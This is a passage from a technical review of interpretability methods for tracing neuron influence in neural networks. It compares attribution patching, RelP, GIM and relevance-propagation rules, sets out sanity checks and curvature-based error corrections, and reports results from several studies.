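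Attribution patching does not get steadily worse as models get larger or deeper. For MLP outputs, its correlation rises from GPT-2 Small to Medium, then drops to almost zero in Large. Pythia-410M has four times as many layers as Pythia-70M but nearly the same correlation, and Gemma2-2B has more than twice as many layers as GPT-2 Small but a far higher correlation. If the main cause were gradient noise that builds up with depth, the correlation should fall more steadily as layers are added. Something about particular models, or particular blocks in them, seems to matter more.

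The jump in Pearson correlation from 0.195 to 0.992 may reflect better scores for a few blocks. One candidate is the first MLP block, which Nanda had already found hard to approximate in GPT-2 Small and which shows a clear improvement in the RelP study's plots. If one block has by far the largest effect and a method scores it near zero, the correlation can be close to zero even if all the other estimates are right. Errors do seem to be concentrated in this way, at least in the GPT-2 experiments of *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*.

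For attention outputs, attribution patching has correlations of 0.879 or higher in six of the eight models, which leaves little room for improvement. It does badly only in GPT-2 Large and Qwen2-7B. RelP fixes the problem in GPT-2 Large but only partly in Qwen2-7B.

Both methods weaken on Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the study. For MLP outputs, RelP's scores have a correlation of 0.622 with the patching effects, so a linear fit explains about 39% of the variance in those effects, compared with 22% for attribution patching. RelP reaches 0.981 on Qwen2-0.5B with the same rules, so gated MLPs alone can't explain the drop. Current models are often much larger than Qwen2-7B, but the study includes no other model of its size, so we can't tell whether RelP generally weakens in larger models or has a problem with this one.

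The study also doesn't test the rules separately. For GPT-2, the gain must come from freezing the normalisation scale, freezing the activation function's factor, or both. Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 small did not make attribution patching more accurate, which suggests that the gain comes from freezing the activation function's factor. But when Edin and colleagues dropped one rule at a time from GIM, freezing the normalisation was one of the two rules that mattered most. They were scoring input words in newer models, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

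Pearson correlation also ignores overall scale, so a method that doubled every effect would still get a correlation of 1. The figures are therefore better evidence that RelP can find important blocks than that its scores can be read as effect sizes.

This evidence is indirect for tracing a late neuron, for two reasons. First, the target was always the output, so the path from the source ran through all the remaining layers. A late neuron is closer to the source, which might make both methods more accurate, but the study didn't test this. Second, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues summed the scores over all the coordinates of each component. An MLP block's total can be right even if the scores of its thousands of neurons are wrong, because errors of opposite sign cancel in the sum.

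A second experiment used finer units on a grammar task in Pythia-70M. These were features from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few active features. Circuits selected with RelP were about as faithful as those selected with ten-step integrated gradients, and required a fraction of the computation. The evaluation left out the first third of each circuit because early units often respond to specific words that may not appear in the test prompts. The results therefore provide little evidence about early units.

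### Connections between whole components

The advantage of modified backward rules over plain gradients can disappear when the model, units and test change. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark measures how well a method's scores identify the connections that a model needs for a task. For each method, it builds circuits from the highest-scoring connections, ranging from 0.1% of all connections to the full model. It sets all other connections to their values from a counterfactual prompt and measures faithfulness, the share of the model's original performance that remains.

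Arora and colleagues ran RelP on this benchmark with Llama 3.1 8B, using whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the units. The tasks were completing a sentence with a name, arithmetic, questions about the colour of an object, and easy and hard school science questions. They reported the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and the ideal value of 1, averaged across all circuit sizes, so lower is better.

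| Method | Names | Arithmetic | Colours | Easy science | Hard science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| IG-inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| IG-activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

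RelP and plain attribution patching tie at 0.08. RelP was better on hard science questions and worse on easy ones and on colours, and its figures are for the best variant that Arora and colleagues tried. On two tasks, almost every gradient method is close to perfect, so those tasks don't show which is better. A single ordinary gradient did as well here as any other method, even though the model, with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, is deep enough for noisy gradients to be a concern.

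Edin and colleagues object to this measure because it uses the sizes of the scores and ignores their signs. If a method correctly finds that a connection works against the right answer, the connection enters the circuit early and lowers the circuit's faithfulness, so the method gets a worse result.

The benchmark's other measure keeps the signs and averages faithfulness, so higher is better. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out connections that hurt performance. On the same model and tasks, GIM averaged 1.66 and attribution patching 0.80. GIM shares two rules with RelP, the frozen normalisation and the halving, but keeps a modified gradient through the softmax. So modified rules may help more with getting the signs right than with finding which connections matter, although there is no figure for RelP on this measure.

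GIM's scores poorly estimated the effects of single patches. *When Attribution Patching Lies* took the five attention heads with the largest patching effects and measured the average error of their scores as a percentage of the range of true effects. On the name task, GIM's error was 54.7% in GPT-2 and 30.6% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 18.1% and 19.8% for ordinary attribution patching. GIM was significantly worse in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. The study left out RelP because RelP works with different units.

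This is less of a contradiction than it seems. GIM, by design, ignores compensation by normalisation and the softmax, so it should overestimate the effect of patching a single head. The overestimate shows up in an error measure but may not show up in a correlation. The ordinary gradient plus a correction may therefore work better for predicting the result of a single patch.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* proposes a correction that adds the curvature of the target to the tangent line:

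estimated effect = gradient × change + ½ × curvature × change²

In Llama 3.1 8B on the name task, this reduced the error from 19.8% to 8.4%, and to 3.5% when the study split the change into five steps. But it needs separate backward passes for each component, which takes a lot of compute for millions of neurons. The error also fell by only 2–7% for neurons after the activation function, where this kind of tracing most needs the improvement.

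Two methods may both find useful circuits but find different ones. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared RelP and IG-inputs across six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The two methods' scores for components on the same example had an average rank correlation of 0.36. For the same task, their circuits shared 23% of the components that appeared in either one, and 16% of the neurons, but the circuits that IG-inputs found for two different tasks shared 56% of their components. For most tasks, removing either method's circuit hurt the model more than removing random units did. The choice of backward rule can therefore change the explanation more than the choice of task does, and checking whether removing a circuit hurts the model is too weak a test to decide between the explanations.

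### What frozen attention leaves unexplained

An early neuron can influence a late neuron at another position in two ways. It can add to the value vector that a head copies to the late neuron's position, or it can change a query or key and so determine which position the head copies from. Freezing the attention weights removes the second way, so a neuron that acts only through queries and keys gets a score of exactly zero.

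In the earlier softmax example, suppose an early neuron raises the attention weight from 0.12 to almost 1. Frozen attention gives this neuron a score of zero, although the ordinary gradient is fairly accurate here. If the neuron instead lowers the weight from almost 1 to 0.12, freezing barely changes the score, because the softmax is saturated and the ordinary gradient is already close to zero.

A trace with frozen attention therefore shows which early neurons supplied the information that the heads moved, but not which neurons determined where the heads attended. If a question is about a person named several sentences earlier, the trace could include neurons that represent facts about the person but omit those that made the heads attend to the right name. Edin and colleagues make this objection, arguing that freezing attention discards potentially crucial information.

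Keeping the softmax in the backward pass can nonetheless make the scores worse. You et al. compared the two options on a 12-layer BERT model that they had fine-tuned to classify texts as positive or negative. One method froze the attention weights. The other split the relevance equally between weights and values, then passed the weights' half back through a linear approximation of the softmax. On short film-review excerpts, the frozen-attention scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the effect of removing single tokens, compared with 0.22 for the other method. On full-length reviews, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Integrated gradients had a correlation of about zero on both datasets.

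Freezing attention helped most in the middle and later layers. You et al. suggest that the linear approximation fails there because attention is often spread evenly over many positions, so small changes in the attention scores reveal little about the effect of removing a token. If so, passing relevance through the softmax adds errors that outweigh the information it preserves. But these experiments trace the output back to input tokens in a single small model. A different test, which removed many tokens in order of importance, also slightly favoured the method without frozen attention on the short excerpts.

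Researchers can keep the frozen rule for neurons and investigate attention separately. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* treats RelP scores as hypotheses about which neurons matter, then uses a method similar to path patching to find the attention heads connected to each neuron. For a late neuron, the equivalent would be to patch the queries and keys of the heads that bring information to its position and measure the change in its activation.

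## When does a clear trace say nothing about the late neuron?

A trace can single out a handful of early neurons and satisfy conservation, yet contain nothing specific to the late neuron it started from. This happens when the method would rank the early neurons the same way for any other late neuron. Unlike scores that are near zero or widely scattered, an insensitive trace looks successful, and a researcher cannot detect the problem by tracing only one late neuron.

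### How the target drops out of the backward pass

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that relevance-propagation rules cause this failure when they pass back only positive contributions. The main example is the z⁺-rule. Where the plain rule splits a relevance of 8 into 12 and −4 for contributions of 6 and −2, the z⁺-rule ignores the negative contribution and gives all 8 to the first input. In general, input *i* receives the share

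shareᵢ = [wᵢaᵢ]⁺ / Σₖ [wₖaₖ]⁺

where [ ]⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each layer's shares form a matrix with no negative entries, and the backward pass multiplies these matrices together.

To illustrate the effect of the multiplication, suppose a network has two neurons per layer and every layer passes relevance back through a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Dividing the entries by 3 would turn them into shares without changing the direction of the result. The traces of the two late neurons start as (1, 0) and (0, 1). For comparison, the last two columns use a matrix with a negative entry, with rows (2, −1) and (1, 2).

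| Layers back | Positive matrix, first late neuron | Positive matrix, second late neuron | Signed matrix, first late neuron | Signed matrix, second late neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | (2, 11) | (−11, 2) |
| 4 | (41, 40) | (40, 41) | (−7, 24) | (−24, −7) |
| 5 | (122, 121) | (121, 122) | (−38, 41) | (−41, −38) |

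With the positive matrix, the total relevance triples at each layer, but the difference between the two early neurons' scores stays at 1. After five layers, the two traces are only about half a degree apart. With the signed matrix, they stay at right angles. The positive matrix therefore makes the traces of two unrelated targets nearly identical, which is the reverse of shattering, where the gradients for two similar inputs become unrelated.

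Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form

C = c γᵀ

For any starting vector *v*, the trace is C*v* = c(γᵀ*v*). Since γᵀ*v* is a single number, the late neuron can change the trace's scale or sign but not its direction. The proof assumes that the layers' matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Columns without negative entries are orthogonal only if no row is nonzero in both, which means the two neurons share no inputs.

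Skip connections slow the convergence but don't necessarily stop it. If each layer adds only a little to what the skip connection carries past it, the matrix might have rows (1.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1.1). After five layers the traces are (1.74, 0.74) and (0.74, 1.74), which are still easy to tell apart. After twenty layers they are (19.7, 18.7) and (18.7, 19.7), only three degrees apart. So a rule that distinguishes late neurons across a few layers may fail to do so across many.

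### Measuring the convergence in image classifiers

Sixt and colleagues tested several methods with modified backward rules on three image classifiers: a small network with six layers of weights, VGG-16, and ResNet-50, which has skip connections. They used 200 images for each classifier. One test compared the map of important pixels for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. For methods that pass back mainly positive relevance, the similarity between the two maps was very close to 1, where 1 means identical. For the other methods, it was between 0.4 and 0.8. In VGG-16, one photograph's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable.

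Sixt and colleagues also measured the convergence directly. They replaced the relevance at the final layer with two random vectors, passed both back through the network and computed the cosine similarity between the results at every layer. A value of 1 means that the results point the same way, so nothing remains of the difference between the starting vectors. They repeated this with five random vectors per image. This test is the most relevant to late neurons because a trace from a late neuron also starts from a vector at some layer, with a 1 for that neuron and zeros elsewhere.

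Nearly all the modified rules reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The z⁺-rule exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network, so the failure doesn't require a very deep network. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices shaped like VGG-16's layers, the vectors were identical to within the computer's precision after seven multiplications.

Of the modified rules, only DeepLIFT did not converge. It compares each activation with its value on a reference input and passes back positive and negative differences separately, but the two still mix at every layer because a negative difference that passes through a negative weight counts as positive. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, the method converged like the others. This is good evidence for their explanation, since they changed only what their theory identifies as essential.

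The problem may have gone unnoticed for years because standard image datasets show one object per picture, so a map that highlights the object looks right whichever class it is supposed to explain.

### Which relevance rules have this problem?

The theorem covers every rule that produces only non-negative matrices. These rules include the z⁺-rule, which appears in the literature under several names, and the other rules of Deep Taylor Decomposition, an early theoretical basis for relevance propagation.

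Some rules allow negative relevance but give it less weight. The αβ-rule multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative ones by β, with α − β = 1. For contributions of 6 and −2 and a relevance of 8, the common choice α = 2, β = 1 gives scores of 16 and −8. The theorem doesn't apply here, but this version still converged in the experiments. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was weaker in VGG-16 but still considerable in ResNet-50, and the maps were noisy.

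The γ-rule lies between the plain rule and the z⁺-rule. It multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ, so with γ = 1 the same example gives 9.6 and −1.6. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) notes that the γ-rule becomes the z⁺-rule as γ grows without limit. The risk therefore depends on γ and the number of layers, and a researcher using this rule should measure the convergence.

The plain rule, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used in RelP, did not converge, and its matrices have entries of both signs. The other transformer rules freeze positive quantities, such as the normalisation scale, but the weight matrices around them also have entries of both signs. The theorem therefore does not apply to RelP, and neither does criticism of "relevance propagation" based on the z⁺-rule.

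A method with negative entries can still be insensitive to the target. For example, a matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) gives (122, −121) and (−121, 122) after five layers. The two rows have opposite signs, but ranking their entries by size is useless for telling the two late neurons apart. The RelP experiments always started from output scores, so they don't show how much traces from different late neurons have in common.

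In the positive example, subtracting one target's trace from the other's recovers a difference between the late neurons: (122, 121) − (121, 122) = (1, −1). But this difference is less than 1% of either score, so a small error in the original traces could overwhelm it. Sixt and colleagues examined a published method of this kind and concluded that it does not remove the underlying convergence. They reached the same conclusion about using the plain rule near the output and an αβ-rule in the earlier layers. With this combination in VGG-16, the later layers could make whole regions of the map stronger or weaker, but could not change which details stood out within a region.

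### Randomising the network's weights

Sixt and colleagues built on a test from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). Saliency maps score the pixels of an image for their effect on a classifier's output. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting with the last layer and working down, and checked whether the maps changed. They also randomised single layers, and trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. If a map stays the same after the network has lost what it learned, the map can't be explaining what the network learned.

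Plain gradient maps changed a lot as layers were randomised, but Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU, produced nearly the same maps throughout. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that doesn't use a trained network. Sixt and colleagues later found a bug in the original code that had kept the maps identical even when early layers were randomised. After they fixed it, randomising the last layer still left the maps unchanged.

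For activation × gradient and integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. The sizes of the scores stayed similar after randomisation, because both methods multiply by the input and the input hadn't changed. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original map dropped to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

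Later papers accepted that an explanation should depend on the model, but disputed what the test shows. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had biased the test. If a picture contains a single digit on a blank background, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit, so correct maps for the two would look alike. They built tasks where the correct maps should differ, for example by pairing an espresso with a baboon and asking only about the espresso. Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks, with maps that highlighted the espresso in the trained network and both objects in the random one. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reported that results also depend on how the weights are randomised.

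Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two objections to these checks that matter for tracing neurons. They proved that a map of random noise gets an excellent result because its similarity to any other map is close to zero, which gives shattered gradients an advantage. Randomising from the top can also leave much of the network's behaviour intact, in which case a good explanation should stay partly the same. In ResNet-34, for example, the output scores before and after randomising one layer were clearly correlated because the skip connection carried the signal past that layer.

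Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation predicted the effects of blurring image patches better than gradient methods did, despite doing worse under randomisation. These findings are compatible because an insensitive method can correctly find the part of the image that matters to almost every output, and blurring that part will lower the score being tested. But the resulting map doesn't show why this output differs from another one.

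Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only to check whether a method responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tries to improve the test instead. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, which made gradient methods look worse and slightly narrowed the gap between methods. Another randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes. No method was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset.

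### Explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends this concern from saliency maps to interpretability research generally. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The paper collects reports of similar results from neural networks with random weights, including apparently meaningful circuits.

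Its proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis again on systems that lack the supposed mechanism. The researcher chooses a measure of success, such as the correlation between attribution scores and intervention effects, and computes it for the real network and for *B* altered ones. Then

p = (1 + number of altered networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 altered networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. An altered network can have fully random weights, one randomised block, or rotated activations at one layer, or it can be a checkpoint from early in training. Several of these need no more compute than one forward pass.

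The paper tested the idea on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn to classify sentiment from them even if the network has computed nothing about sentiment.

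Early neurons in a random network do influence its late neurons, and a good attribution method should trace that influence correctly. If a method agrees with patching equally well in a trained and a random network, this undermines only the claim that its traces reveal something the network learned, not the accuracy of the traces. To test whether a trace is specific to one late neuron, it is better to compare it with the trace for another late neuron in the same network.

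The paper calls beating a random network a low bar. It argues that the deeper problem is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the same evidence equally well. In an extreme case from *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) searched for small sets of neurons that preserve VGG-16's response to an image, using an algorithm designed to choose irrelevant ones. The algorithm repeatedly removed the least important active neuron, and each removal could switch on neurons that had been off. When 10% of the neurons remained, about 69% of them had been inactive in the original network. Such a set can reproduce the target's value without containing the neurons that originally produced it. Checking which neurons were active in the original run would reveal this problem, but comparing the set with random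 neurons would not.

### Checks on a trace

Changing the target is the cheapest check. The researcher traces several other late neurons in the same layer, at the same token position and on the same input, which takes one backward pass each, and compares the signed scores. Some similarity is normal, because all these neurons read the same residual stream. It can also come from the activations alone. Suppose three early neurons have activations of 100, 1 and 1, and two late neurons have these gradients:

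| | Late neuron A | Late neuron B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | (0.5, 1, −1) | (0.4, −1, 1) | −0.82 |
| Activation × gradient | (50, 1, −1) | (40, −1, 1) | 0.998 |

One very active early neuron can dominate the traces of two late neurons even when the method has distinguished between them. That early neuron may really influence both. If the gradients or propagation coefficients for the two late neurons are also nearly identical, the attribution rule itself may be producing results that barely depend on which late neuron is traced.

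Patching can then show whether the similarity is real. The researcher patches the early neurons that scored highest for A, then in a separate run those that scored highest for B, and records both late neurons each time. If each set mainly affects its own target, the traces are specific. If both sets affect both targets about equally, the early neurons have a general influence and the similar traces are correct. If patching separates the targets but the scores do not, the similarity comes from the attribution method.

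The test that randomises later layers has to be adapted for a late neuron, because layers after the target don't affect its trace. The adapted test randomises the layers between the early neurons and the target. It also randomises the target's own input weights, because the residual stream carries a signal directly past the layers in between. The early activations stay fixed, which keeps the scores comparable. The researcher should confirm that the late neuron's activation has changed before expecting the trace to change. Starting the backward pass from random vectors, as Sixt and colleagues did, tests the backward rule without altering any weights. A method can pass either test because of noise, so only a failure is informative.

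A comparison with random source neurons tests whether the selected neurons matter more than others. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed circuits of 20 units that four language models appeared to use to distinguish living from non-living things. Faithfulness fell to between 0.014 and 0.056, compared with 0.58 to 0.76 for the comparison sets. This large gap concerns the models' output rather than a late neuron. For a late neuron, the comparison sets should come from the same layers and token positions as the selected neurons and have activations of similar size, since patching a very active neuron can have a large effect regardless of the trace. The researcher should also measure the effects on a second late neuron, because a set of generally influential neurons would affect almost any target more than random ones would.

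## How can a failed trace be told from a real absence of influence?

Suppose a researcher traces a late neuron and an early neuron gets a score of 0.001. The early neuron may have no influence, or the gradient may have missed its influence, for instance because of saturation or cancellation. The score can't distinguish these cases, so the researcher has to measure something else. Some tests need almost no extra computation and others need thousands of extra runs, so it makes sense to start with the ones that need the least.

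### Two cheap checks

Attribution patching runs the model on both prompts, so the researcher knows how much the late neuron's activation differs between them. That difference must come from the tokens, and in a linear network the token embeddings' scores would add up to it exactly. If the late neuron's activation goes from 0.2 to 3.0 but the scores add up to 0.1, the trace has failed somewhere. This check doesn't show where it failed, and a correct total doesn't prove that the individual scores are right.

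The next check runs one more backward pass, from the same late neuron in the other prompt's run, and compares the slopes. In the earlier attention example, a patch moves *z* from 8 to −2 and lowers the attention weight by 0.88. The slope at 8 predicts a change of −0.003, while the slope at −2 predicts −1.05. A disagreement this large is a clear warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because both ends may be flat. If *z* goes from 8 to −8, the slope is about 0.0003 at both ends, but the weight falls by more than 0.99. The slopes can also disagree for other reasons, because the two runs differ in every neuron, not just the one being scored.

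### Measuring the curvature

*When Attribution Patching Lies* offers a more direct test. Let M(a) be the target as a function of the patched activation *a*, and let δ be the change in *a*. A Taylor expansion gives

M(a + δ) − M(a) = M′(a) · δ + ½ · M″(a) · δ² + remainder

The first term on the right is the attribution patching estimate, so the other two are its error. The reliability score compares the leading part of the error with the estimate:

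reliability score = |½ · M″(a) · δ²| / |M′(a) · δ|

A high reliability score means, despite the name, that the estimate is unreliable. For example, if M(a) = 4a − 2a² and *a* moves from 0 to 1, the slope at 0 is 4, so the estimate is 4, but the true effect is 2. The second derivative is −4, so the curvature term is −2 and the reliability score is 2/4 = 0.5. Adding the curvature term to the estimate gives 2, which is exact because this function has no higher-order terms.

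An attention head's output has many coordinates, so M″ becomes the Hessian (H), a table with one second derivative for each pair of coordinates. This table is usually too large to compute, but the correction needs only the Hessian-vector product Hδ, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves in the direction δ. The software computes the gradient, takes its dot product with δ, which gives a single number, and differentiates that number. In the study's timings, this took almost three times as long as attribution patching.

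For large patches, the multi-step version divides δ into K equal steps, computes the slope and curvature at the start of each, and adds up the results. If the function is smooth enough, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

The correction requires the curvature of the whole network between the patched unit and the target, where most of the error arises. The curvature of the neuron's own activation function is much smaller and almost unrelated to the network's curvature, and correcting with the activation function's curvature alone produced errors above 750%.

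Correcting each neuron separately takes more compute than patching it, so the correction saves compute only if it covers many neurons at once. The study describes a version that does this with two backward passes, but each neuron's correction then includes its interactions with all the others. For example, suppose the target is *a* × *b*, and both *a* and *b* go from 0 to 1. Patching either one alone has no effect, but the shared calculation gives each a correction of ½.

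### How well the reliability score finds bad estimates

The study tested the score on 3,600 measurements of attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. Out of 100 estimates, the threshold would flag 40, of which about 14 are bad, and miss about two bad ones, so a flag is a reason to check an estimate rather than reject it.

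Most of the difficulty was with components whose activations changed very little. Outside the quarter with the smallest changes, a bad estimate got a higher reliability score than a good one more than 97% of the time in every model tested. The researcher can measure these changes from the two forward passes, and so knows in advance where the score is less dependable.

For example, attribution patching underestimated the effect of an attention head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated names. The head's effect on the name-completion task was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The estimate's reliability score was 1.32, far above the threshold, which correctly flagged it as unreliable. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, recovering only about 40% of the missing effect.

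### Where the correction helps little

The table gives the average error, as a percentage of the range of true effects, for the five attention heads with the largest effects on the output. In the year task, the model completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should prefer a year later than 1732.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With curvature | With curvature, five steps |
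|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, years | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

With five steps, the correction reduced the error most on names, by 84% in GPT-2 and 82% in Llama 3.1 8B. On factual prompts, five steps reduced the error by only 6% to 8% in the three models in the table, and by 21% in Gemma-2-2B and 23% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On names in Pythia-410M, the single-step correction more than doubled the error because the patches were too large for the curvature at the starting point to predict their effects well. With five steps, the error there was only slightly lower than with no correction.

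Adding more steps may not remove the remaining error. Integrated gradients, applied to one head at a time, should approach the exact patching effect as the number of steps grows, but on names in Pythia-410M, its error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. Something besides smooth curvature probably causes part of the remaining error.

In Pythia-410M, the correction reduced the median error only from 4.3% to 4.0% for neurons measured after the activation function, compared with 35.2% to 11.7% for neurons measured before it. The low error after the activation function is encouraging for tracing influence from early neurons. But a late neuron used as the target adds its own activation function at the end of the path, so it is still worth computing that function exactly, as described earlier.

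All these errors concern the model's output. Estimates may be better for a late neuron, because it is closer to the source than the output is. In GPT-2 small, the study's measure of how quickly the curvature changes during a patch had a median of 0.065 for sources in the first layer and 0.0001 for those in the last. Almost nothing lies between the last layer and the output. Gemma-2-2B showed no such trend, so proximity may not always help.

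### When the score itself is near zero

The reliability score divides by the estimate, so it becomes huge or undefined for the neurons at issue here. The study treats an estimate of exactly zero as infinitely unreliable, which would flag every irrelevant neuron too. For these cases it recommends a bound on the absolute error:

|error| ≤ |½ · M″(a) · δ²| + L|δ|³/6

L is the fastest rate at which the curvature changes along the patch. If the right-hand side is small compared with the effects the researcher cares about, the low score reflects a real lack of influence. In practice, L has to be estimated. The study did this by measuring the curvature at three points along each patch, and the resulting bound on the remainder held for 82% of head-and-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. Most of the failures in GPT-2 were in the first layer, where the earliest sources are.

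A strongly saturated unit shows why measurements at the starting point are not enough. For the attention weight when *z* moves from 8 to −2:

| Method | Change in the weight |
|---|---|
| Slope at 8 | −0.003 |
| Slope and curvature at 8 | −0.02 |
| Slope and curvature, five steps | −0.95 |
| Actual change | −0.88 |

The reliability score of about 5 correctly flags the estimate, but the single-step correction still misses almost all of the effect. The five-step correction works because its later steps start outside the flat region.

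With ReLU, checking the curvature can also miss a real influence. In the toy network without its direct connection, the slope and curvature at *a* = 0 are both exactly zero, although moving *a* to 1 raises *z* by 3. Detecting the influence requires a measurement beyond the ReLU's kink, and the simplest one is the patch itself.

### Putting a limit on what was missed

Kramár and colleagues recommend patching neurons one at a time in order of their scores. This exposes neurons whose scores are too high, but it doesn't find influential neurons far down the list. For those, they patch random subsets of the neurons outside the shortlist. Each run includes each remaining neuron with a small probability *p*, such as 1%, and patches all the included neurons together. Then

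estimated effect of n = average effect of runs that patch n − average effect of runs that don't

If each run patches a random 1% of neurons, ten thousand runs patch each neuron about 100 times. If effects are roughly additive, averaging over a neuron's runs cancels out the contributions of the other neurons patched with it. This method can therefore test a million neurons with a hundredth of the runs needed to patch them individually.

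The method then uses Welch's t-test, which compares two averages with different amounts of variation, to find the smallest limit θ such that the data rule out a larger effect for every remaining neuron. The neuron with the weakest evidence against a large effect sets θ. If that neuron's estimated effect is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01, its true effect is below about 0.044 with 99% confidence, and so are the effects of all the others. Testing more neurons raises θ, because the largest estimate tends to grow by chance alone. Among a million neurons with no effect and the same standard error, the largest estimate would be around 0.05, which gives a θ of about 0.07.

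Kramár and colleagues tested the method on neurons and attention components outside the top 1,024. In one test, the limit fell to the size of the largest missed effect fairly early. In another, there was no large missed effect, and the limit kept falling as they added runs.

Like single-neuron patching, the method can miss neurons that affect the target only together. If the target changes only when a run patches both A and B, then at *p* = 1% only one in a hundred runs that patch A also patches B. Each neuron's estimated effect is about 1% of their joint effect, so both look unimportant. Effects of opposite sign can also cancel when averaged over many prompts.

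If the researcher records the activations of many late neurons, the same random-subset runs can provide limits for all of them, whereas a backward pass covers only one target.

Individually patching a random sample of neurons can also improve the estimates for unpatched ones. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* used 256 patches per layer on MLP neurons. Some went to a sample spread evenly across high and low scores, and the rest went to the highest-scoring neurons. The sample's median error was then used to correct the estimate for every unpatched neuron. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with patching only the highest-scoring neurons with the same compute. Using the median error of the highest-scoring neurons instead made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings, so the sample has to be representative.

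Adding the same correction to every unpatched neuron can't identify a neuron that the scores missed. But with or without the correction, the procedure found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects, in layers of up to 14,336 neurons. Highly influential neurons with very low scores therefore seem to have been rare on these tasks, at least for effects on the output.

### Does the trace hold up on other prompts and settings?

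A neuron that scores low in one trace may score high in another. Méloux and colleagues found that for the exact patching effects of connections in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was typically about half the mean. For attribution patching estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

In one test, the whole search for a circuit was repeated on 100 resampled datasets, using integrated gradients. Similarity between two circuits was measured by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number found in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. With reworded prompts it averaged 0.80, but that average leaves out one of the tasks.

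Changing the settings could lower the index further. When Méloux and colleagues changed how they combined scores across prompts and which replacement values they used, the index fell to 0.086 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the year task. The two circuits had 10 and 28 connections and shared only three. Because of their difference in size, the index could not have exceeded 0.36. Both circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so this test of behaviour gives no reason to prefer either one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also warns that a recovered circuit may not be the only one that explains a behaviour.

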